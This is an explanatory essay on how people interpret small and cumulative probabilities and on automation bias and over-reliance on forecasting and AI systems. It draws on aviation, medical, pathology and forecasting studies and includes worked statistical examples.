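Few people have a sense of whether one in a million is a lot or a little. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave people the chances of a serious accident at chemical plants and tested whether they could judge which plants were safer. The probabilities differed by orders of magnitude, but people needed a good deal of context to tell the risks apart.

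Comparing a small probability with a single familiar risk, such as the chance of dying in a car accident, may not give people enough context to judge it. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman concluded that people need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, which call up their own feelings about risk. They explained this by evaluability, the idea that a figure has little influence on people who cannot tell whether it is high or low. Similarly, a traveller quoted a price of 40,000 in an unfamiliar currency can repeat the number but can't use it to decide whether to buy.

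This failure differs from those in the rain surveys, where people attached the percentage to the wrong event. Someone can know which accident, plant and year a one-in-a-million forecast refers to and still react the same way they would to a forecast of one in 10,000. If protection is worth buying at one in 10,000 but not at one in a million, they will get one of the decisions wrong. Comparison scales are one possible remedy.

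### Noise, complexity and doubt

In models that use weighting functions, overweighting small probabilities is a stable part of how people value risk. Some researchers think much of it comes from error instead.

The simplest version of this argument is the end-of-scale effect, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* attributes to Baron and colleagues (2014). Suppose the true chance is 2% and everyone's estimate is off by five points, half too high and half too low. The first half say 7%. The second half can't say −3%, so they say 0%. The average is 3.5%, although nobody tended to exaggerate. The reverse happens at 98%, where the average is 96.5%.

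In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber propose that people who don't know how to value a gamble move towards a middling answer. They asked people to value gambles and to say how sure they were that their valuations were right. Those who were less sure gave valuations that varied less with the probability, so they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones more than the others did.

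In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea asked participants to value ordinary gambles, and also sure payments that they had to work out from the same figures. For a gamble with a 10% chance of $25, for example, the matching payment was a tenth of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Participants overvalued these payments when the percentage was small and undervalued them when it was large, much as they did with the gambles. Attitudes to risk cannot explain these errors, because the payments carried no risk. Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of the calculation.

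In a 2025 comment on Oprea's paper, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued that many participants had not understood the sure payments. Most had made mistakes on the questions that tested whether they followed the instructions. Those who made none valued the sure payments roughly correctly but still showed the usual pattern for gambles. This suggests that some probability weighting remains when people understand the task, which is a serious problem for the claim that complexity explains the whole pattern. Complexity could still play a smaller role. People who pass every test may also be those who find such calculations easiest, so excluding everyone else could remove much of the effect that Oprea wanted to measure.

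Whether presenting forecasts more clearly would help depends on which account is right. If people overweight a 1% chance because the arithmetic is hard, a clearer presentation should bring their choices closer to those they would make after careful thought. If they simply care more about small chances than the average payoff suggests, there is no error to correct. Neither account easily explains why some people bid nothing for insurance, since errors that push valuations towards the middle should make most people pay too much.

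Readers may also have good reason to treat a very small probability as larger than stated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, or the model, or someone could have made a mistake in the sums. The full probability of an event is

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

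Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed. If the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure and makes up almost all of the total risk.

Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The possibility of a flawed calculation matters most when the estimated probability is tiny. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Even for tiny probabilities, the possibility of a flaw doesn't justify any particular higher number, because the adjusted estimate depends on how likely the disaster would be if the calculation were wrong, and often nobody knows.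 Records of past forecasts are less help than usual with such small probabilities, since checking even a 1% forecast takes many cases.

### One per cent a year

A small probability can become large when people face it repeatedly. If an event has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, the chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

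| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 92.3% |

Multiplying the yearly chance of a flood by the number of years works well while the result is small, but it overstates the chance over longer periods because some houses flood more than once. For a "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance each year, multiplying gives 100% over a century, but the actual chance of at least one flood is 63%. Most people make the opposite error. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a long series of studies showing that people underestimate how much risk builds up, even when asked to consider a long period.

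Stating the chance over a longer period can therefore change what people do. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take an earthquake risk seriously if they hear that it is 1 in 5 over the 25-year life of a plant than if they hear that it is 1 in 100 each year. They give a similar example for seat belts. A 0.00001 chance of a serious accident on each trip sounds like nothing, but it adds up to about one in three over 50 years of driving. (That works out at a little over two trips a day.)

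Chaudhry and colleagues ran six experiments in which participants' choices had real financial consequences. More people chose protection when they were shown the chance of at least one loss over a longer period, and this effect didn't shrink when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the results. This is encouraging, but the effect might still fade for homeowners who see year after year pass without a flood, because 30 years in a house gives them far more time to forget a warning than an experiment does.

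People in the experiments reacted mostly to the bigger number, but they responded less to the size of the probability when the period was longer. This is partly justified, because a 26% chance over 200 years is only about 0.15% a year, a much lower annual risk than a 26% chance over 30 years.

Stating a risk over a longer period can also mislead if the cost of protection is still given for one year. Suppose flood insurance costs 500 a year and covers a loss of 100,000. At a 1% yearly chance of a flood, the average loss is 1,000 a year, so the insurance is worth buying. Over 30 years, the premiums total 15,000 and the average loss is 30,000, so the decision is the same. But if the insurance cost 2,000 a year, a seller who showed that one-year premium next to the 26% chance of a flood over 30 years would make the insurance look worth buying, even though it costs twice the average yearly loss.

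### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The way researchers ask for a small probability can change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, found this while studying threats to human survival. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated such threats for four months without much changing each other's views. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

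The institute then asked the same people again, but had them answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

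The first of these medians is 750,000 times smaller than the original 5%. With a world population of about eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means an average of 400 million deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government weighing the costs and benefits of prevention would reach very different conclusions from the two figures, although the same people gave both.

The first answers may have been too high. People often use percentages for fairly likely events, and someone who thinks in whole percentages has no number to choose between 0% and 1%. If they believe extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, they may say 1% even though they would accept one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gives the example of Lina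 Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When an interviewer asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and put the chance at about 15%.

But the second answers may have been too low. The median, 1 in 15 million, is suspiciously close to the figure in the newborn president example. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the institute repeated the survey without the lowest examples, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, in which case neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million was a meaningful estimate.

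The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the institute introduced the examples and switched from percentages to "1 in X" at the same time. Separating the effects would take four groups, with each kind of answer tested both with and without examples. New participants in each group would also help, since people answering a question for the second time may think the researchers want a different answer.

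The survey also did not test how people read forecasts, because it asked them to produce a probability themselves, for an event they had probably thought little about. A test of reading would give some people a forecast of 5% and others a forecast of 1 in 15 million, then compare how worried they were or how much they would pay for protection. The chemical plant experiments come closer to that and suggest that many readers would struggle too. But a person who cannot produce a sensible small probability might still use one well if a forecaster supplied it along with a few comparisons.

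The survey is mainly a reason to distrust public estimates of very unlikely events. Another reason is a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so a headline could use either number.

It isn't clear how far this applies to experts. Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second method on specialists or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and often have settled views on these risks. Experts do give probabilities below 1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress in AI is slow.

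Extinction forecasts are a poor test of which way of asking is more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer. Causes of death make a better test, since official statistics show how common they are. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure, according to Karger, is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example brought the estimate closer to that figure, but this was a single guess, and the institute was still running experiments on whether examples make people more accurate on average.

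## What is automation bias, and does it occur when the system gives a probability?

People can understand a forecast perfectly and still rely on it too much. Psychologists have mostly studied this error with systems that give an instruction or a diagnosis, such as "shut down engine 1" or "cancer". They have studied it much less with systems that give a probability, partly because over-reliance on a probability is harder to define.

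The research began in aviation. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) dates the first recognition of the problem to the late 1980s. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues later coined the term automation bias. Mosier and another psychologist, Linda Skitka, used "commission error" for acting on a system's wrong advice and "omission error" for missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

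### The cockpit experiments

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

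To show that the computer causes such errors, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who don't. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made a more direct comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

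Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

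The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. The table shows the average results for each group.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 71.85 correct responses | 83.03 correct responses |
| 6 with no prompt | 0.18 missed (3%) | 2.44 missed (41%) |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | no prompt to follow | 3.92 wrong prompts followed (65%) |
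| All 100 | 83.68 correct responses | 88.67 correct responses |

Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. The students could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the screen. They were no better with the joystick than the students without the aid, so they do not seem to have used the attention they saved for anything else.

But the aid made people more accurate overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong or silent. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on about 20% of events, instead of 12%, for them to do as well without it. Using the aid was therefore sensible, but people were wrong to stop checking it.

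The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both at flagging events and at giving correct instructions, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. Their estimates alone would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little.

### Why people follow the system

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. People also work less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as one of the team. Finally, they may defer to the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

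Another explanation is that people pay too little attention. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it usually works. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are two problems or one. Someone who follows a wrong prompt may never have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in what it showed, or may have read it correctly and believed the computer instead. Deference best explains the third case, and effort and attention explain the first two.

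Skitka tried to separate these explanations by removing the need to check. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The researchers told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, for example 50% and 80%, and asked which engine they would shut down. Students generally followed the more reliable source. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer). A similar test about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

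Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had followed wrong prompts because they failed to check the gauges, not because they saw the readings and dismissed them. This is probably right for many of the errors, but the averages hide differences between students, some of whom leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Choices on paper are also an imperfect guide to behaviour in a cockpit, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine gave the right answer on paper too.

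The evidence on shared responsibility is mixed. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong prompts, with a correlation of 0.66. But people who had stopped checking may have described it that way afterwards. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone, so having a second person didn't help catch the computer's mistakes or make the first person noticeably lazier.

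### From cockpits to AI

In medicine, the effect of wrong advice looks smaller. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), gives a pooled estimate that wrong advice from a computer makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20% of such cases wrong by themselves would get about 25% wrong after bad advice. In studies that recorded doctors' answers before and after the advice, 6% to 11% of answers changed from right to wrong.

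A 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

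These figures compare good suggestions with bad ones, so the gap combines the help from the good ones with the harm from the bad ones. The researchers also wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI's. The study shows that experience only partly protects against a plausible wrong answer, but it didn't measure how often radiologists go wrong with a real product, whose errors might be rarer or easier to spot.

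Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. In one, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, some of which came with a wrong automated diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. In another, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they still relied on it.

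Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts after seeing an algorithm's scores. They were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a Dutch name had a similar score. This suggests that they followed the algorithm selectively, when it agreed with their prejudices, rather than deferring to it in general.

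Most of the studies in the review measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. This can overstate the bias, because some people would have made the same mistake on their own. The review also included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers who found no effect may have published less often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes if doing so took extra effort, which fits the older explanation that people follow a system to save effort. They were also less likely to correct mistakes if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which fits the other older explanation, deference.

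There is less evidence about chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong answers influenced doctors' diagnoses. Many people worry that fluent, confident prose is more persuasive than a flashing message. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but says none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

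### The pathology experiment

Rosbach's team asked 28 pathology experts to look at 20 images of tissue and estimate what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI system in front of them. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

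The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Switching corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, or 7% of all judgments.

On average, however, the experts became more accurate. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because most improvements do not move an estimate across the threshold for the DNA test. Correcting an estimate from 80% to 60% makes it much more accurate but doesn't change the decision about the test, while moving a correct estimate of 27% to 23% could change the patient's treatment.

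The 7% can't be compared with the 65% in the flight simulator, because the 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right. It may also be too high, since no group judged the images twice without AI. An expert's estimate could cross the threshold by moving from 26% one month to 24% the next without any influence from the AI, so some of the 38 changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. The improvement in accuracy is also less certain without such a group, because the experts always used the AI the second time they saw the images.

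### What changes when the output is a probability

In all of these studies, researchers could compare the system's output with a right answer, such as whether a gauge was in the red zone or how many tumour cells there were. A 70% chance of an election win has no such answer, so people who accepted the forecast have not necessarily made a commission error if the candidate loses.

A probability can also prevent one kind of over-reliance. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that people who accept a system's yes or no often neglect the base rate, which is how common the condition is to begin with. They use Bayes' rule to work out how much a positive result should count:

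P(ill, given a flag) = (R × p) / (R × p + F × (1 − p))

Suppose that 5% of patients are ill, and that a system flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 45 who are ill and 95 who are healthy, so a flagged patient has a 32% chance of being ill. A doctor who assumes the chance is 90% because the system catches 90% of cases is relying on it far too much.

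If the system instead gave each of these patients a calibrated 32%, it would already have done this calculation. A doctor could accept the number without over-relying on it, even though about two-thirds of these patients would be healthy. A doctor who lowered the 32% because the disease is rare would be counting the base rate twice.

It isn't clear that people use such numbers this way. Skitka's students chose sensibly when they saw how reliable each source was, which suggests that a stated probability might help. But Mikhaylova and colleagues cite several experiments in which less certain predictions made people less confident in their decisions but no less likely to follow the system. Those people seem to have treated the prediction as a yes or a no and used the probability only to judge how confident to be. These experiments are the most direct evidence that automation bias persists when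 a prediction is presented as uncertain.

Omission errors also change when the system gives a probability. A flood warning system that gives no warning and one that gives a 3% chance may leave a user equally relaxed, but the second has reported the risk. If the 3% is well calibrated and the user acts only at 10% or above, doing nothing is correct, and the occasional flood is bad luck. The user makes an omission error only by ignoring evidence that the forecast left out, such as water already coming under the door.

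### Weight on advice

Since no single probability forecast is plainly wrong, researchers need to measure how far people move towards it. The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone thinks an event has a 40% chance, sees a system's forecast of 70%, and settles on 55%. They have moved 15 of the 30 points between their estimate and the forecast, so the weight they gave the forecast is 15 / 30 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the forecast and 1 if they adopted it.

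A weight of 0.5 may be too high or too low. To find out, we need to know how often the event happens in such cases. The table shows four possibilities for someone who, in each of 100 cases, raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing a forecast of 70%.

| Times the event happened | Best weight | The actual weight of 0.5 was |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | far too high |
| 46 | 0.2 | too high |
| 55 | 0.5 | right |
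| 70 | 1 | too low |

In practice, the estimates differ from case to case. The single weight that would have given the lowest Brier score is then

best weight = sum of (outcome − first estimate) × (advice − first estimate) / sum of (advice − first estimate)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. Over-reliance is the amount by which someone's actual weight exceeds this figure.

The best weight to give the system's forecast depends on how accurate the system is compared with the person. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is the typical size of the system's. When the two are equally accurate, this gives 0.5. If the person is typically off by 20 points and the system by 10, it gives 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8.

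The best weight for the system's forecast also depends on whether the person knows anything that the system doesn't. If the two rely on much of the same information, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a less accurate person will have little to add. In the last example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise the best weight from 0.8 to 1. A person with important private information should give the system less weight, even if it has the better record.

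The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, since the person has no distance to move. A weight above 1 can be reasonable. Suppose an event happens half the time overall, and a person estimates 60% and a system estimates 70% from separate evidence. Bayes' rule combines these into about 78%, and a person who moves from 60% to 78% has a weight of 1.8. Many researchers count any weight above 1 as 1, so they would record this person as simply adopting the system's 70%.

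### Do people give algorithms too much weight?

People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, a preference they called algorithm appreciation. On average, people moved about 45% of the way towards algorithmic advice. Other researchers have found that people can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

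People in such experiments may prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give both too little weight, so algorithm appreciation is not the same as over-reliance. If the advice is at least as accurate as the person receiving it and is based on separate information, a weight of 0.45 on it is slightly too low, and the usual 0.3 is worse.

Later work suggests that the preference depends on the task. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and did not think the task required attention to a person's individual circumstances. People might therefore prefer an algorithm for a rain or election forecast but a human for a medical prognosis. But these preferences do not show how much weight people give an adviser's forecasts, or how much weight those forecasts deserve.

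The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimates a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, and more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The researchers describe the 0.44 as evidence of anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. But some movement towards the AI's estimates was justified, because the pathologists' average error was smaller with its help. Better evidence of anchoring is that they also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor. They moved less in those cases, which suggests that they could partly tell good estimates from bad ones.

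The pathologists' percentages were also not probabilities. A 2022 study by Bence Pálfi and colleagues comes closer. General practitioners judged patients' risk of cancer with help from an algorithm, and they gave its estimate an average weight of about 0.54. This shows that a probability can influence professionals as much as a plain recommendation, but whether 0.54 was too much depends on how the algorithm's record compared with the doctors' own. Later studies have given radiologists an AI system's probabilities and compared the radiologists' judgments with the correct diagnoses.

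### Election night 2018

One well-known case involved a clearly faulty probability forecast, which FiveThirtyEight ran live on the night of the US elections in November 2018. Early in the evening, the forecast overreacted to the first results and briefly made Republicans the favourites to keep the House of Representatives, which the Democrats went on to win. Betting odds and US government bond yields moved after the forecast did.

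If traders copied the forecast, this was automation bias with real money at stake, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did. Traders were watching the same early results that the model used, and some of those were disappointing for Democrats, so the odds and the yields might have moved without any forecast.

Even traders who reacted to the forecast may not have given it too much weight. FiveThirtyEight had a good record, nobody outside the company could immediately see that the model was at fault, and waiting for an explanation could have cost money. A trader might also have disbelieved the forecast and still bet on the Republicans for a few minutes, expecting other people to believe it. Market prices combine all these motives and do not show anyone's first estimate, so there is no way to calculate a weight on advice.

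The episode does show how a fault in a popular forecast could push thousands of people the same way at once. By contrast, when 28 pathologists in a laboratory misjudge an image separately, some guess too high and others too low. Researchers could check whether the forecast had this effect in 2018 by matching trades to its changes, second by second, and looking for moments when it jumped although no new results had arrived.

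## Does confidence in a forecasting system grow faster than knowledge of its accuracy?

Traders who followed FiveThirtyEight's live forecast in 2018 had some reason to trust it, but the site had forecast only three presidential elections by then, far too few to show how good a forecaster is. Reading a forecast, a chart and an explanation may also make people more certain of their own judgment without making them right more often. Excessive trust in a system and overconfidence in oneself need separate evidence, because a person can have one without the other.

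### More facts, the same accuracy

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people's confidence in their own judgment by testing eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races for a living or as a hobby. He described the results in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Each handicapper picked the five facts they would most want to know about a horse from a list of 88, which included its jockey's record and the weight it would carry. They then picked the most useful 10, 20 and 40.

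*Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes an experiment with eight horse-racing handicappers. They ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, without knowing which races they were. They did this four times per race, with five, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse, and said how confident they were each time. On average, they were no more accurate with 40 facts than with five. Three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well when they had five facts, but they were overconfident when they had more.

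The extra facts also made the handicappers less consistent. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes Slovic's report that they often changed their rankings when they judged the same race again, and did so more when they had more facts. Some of the extra facts may have been useful, but people who weigh them differently each time will lose much of the benefit.

Eight people is a small sample, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of more facts from the effect of seeing a race again. A handicapper judging a race for the fourth time might feel surer even with the same five facts. A 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp has the same weakness. Thirty-two psychologists read one person's case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person's personality after each part. They became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

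In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found in three studies that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for how hard it is to use all the information.

People may also not realise how little of the information they use. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. Statistical models of experts' actual predictions describe their methods better than the experts do, and usually show that a few factors largely determined the predictions. Ten more facts barely change such an expert's conclusion, but they make it look better supported.

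Extra information can make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. All participants were given the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half were also told which teams were playing. Those who knew the teams' names were more confident but less accurate. They seem to have relied less on the statistics and more on what they already thought of the teams. A reader who knows a lot about a candidate or a company could likewise give too little weight to a good forecast.

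### Working with AI

An AI system can do most of a task for people, not just give them extra facts. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem.

| | Average, out of 20 problems |
|---|---|
| Score they expected without AI | 11.6 |
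| Score they expected with AI | 16.0 |
| Score they expected from the AI alone | 16.5 |
| Score they thought they had achieved with AI | 16.5 |
| Actual score with AI | 13.0 |

Participants using AI scored about three points higher than people who took the same test without it in an earlier study, but they overestimated their scores by 3.5 points. Nobody scored above 16, and the average estimate was higher than that.

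The participants may have misjudged mainly the AI. They had expected it to solve 16.5 problems by itself, and afterwards they estimated their own score at 16.5 too. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of this research, which had two experiments and about 500 participants, half of whom worked without AI. The researchers promised extra pay to people who judged their own performance accurately, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the overestimates.

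*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI removes a clue people normally use to judge their own ability. A novice's essay usually shows inexperience, so the writer can learn about their skill by reading it. With AI, a novice can produce an essay as good as an expert's and learn nothing about their skill.

AI doesn't always make people overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which participants predicted their scores on a final test and, on average, guessed too low. Those who had no AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and those who had an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, on a scale where the largest possible error was six. The differences between conditions were small enough to be chance.

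### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the logic experiment, people judged the AI's work and their own at once. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied only how people judge the AI's work. Participants saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than those of 2026.

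The researchers measured how well people could separate the models' right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people had given the right one a higher probability 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out much of the useful information in those probabilities.

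Longer explanations made people more confident in the system but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Extra information had a similar effect on Slovic's handicappers, except that it raised their confidence in their own predictions.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which weakens this result as evidence of misplaced trust. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the questions right and PaLM2 got 50%, so someone who knew roughly how well the models did on ordinary questions would have overestimated them on this set. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is the more important result, because it does not depend on the choice of questions in the same way.

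People were better at judging the model's answers when its explanations expressed doubt about the ones with a low internal probability. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most people lacked the expertise to find a better answer, so knowing that the model was probably wrong did not help them much.

### What a short record proves

A short record of success justifies only limited confidence in a forecasting system. Suppose a system has made ten forecasts of 90% and all ten events have happened. If the system is calibrated, the chance of this is 0.9^10, or 35%. If it is overconfident and its "90%" events happen 75% of the time, the chance is 0.75^10, or 5.6%. The perfect record is therefore only about six times as likely if the system is calibrated as if it is overconfident.

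More generally, the odds in favour of the calibrated system change by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.75)^hits × (0.1 / 0.25)^misses = 1.2^hits × 0.4^misses

| Events that happened, out of ten | What the record favours |
|---|---|
| 10 | the calibrated system, by 6.2 to 1 |
| 9 | the calibrated system, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 8 | the overconfident system, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 7 | the overconfident system, by 4.4 to 1 |

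The user's conclusion should also depend on what they believed beforehand. Someone who thinks only a quarter of such systems are calibrated, and the rest overconfident in this way, should raise the probability that this one is calibrated from 25% to 67% after ten hits in a row. They should be even more cautious if they heard of the system because of its perfect record. Among 50 overconfident systems, about three would get all ten right by luck, and the makers of those three would be the ones with a perfect record to advertise.

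A user may want to know the actual rate, instead of choosing between two possibilities. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

cases. For a rate of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so each new forecast teaches the user less than the one before. These 138 cases check only the forecasts of 90%. Checking a system to within 5 points in each tenth of the scale, from 0–10% to 90–100%, would take about 2,600 forecasts.

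Rare events are harder still. If ten events forecast at 1% all fail to happen, the forecasts look perfect. But if the true rate were 5%, ten such events would all fail to happen 60% of the time. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we can set the chance of no events in n cases to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the rate of an event could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without one, and it takes 300 such cases to show that the rate is probably below 1%. If the owner of the riverside shop received a 1% flood forecast every week for half a year and saw no flood, the true chance of a flood could, on this evidence alone, still be as high as almost 11% a week, which is above the 10% at which the barriers are worth putting up.

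These calculations treat every case as independent, but forecasts for two neighbouring towns on the same day often fail together, so the second adds little evidence about the system's accuracy.

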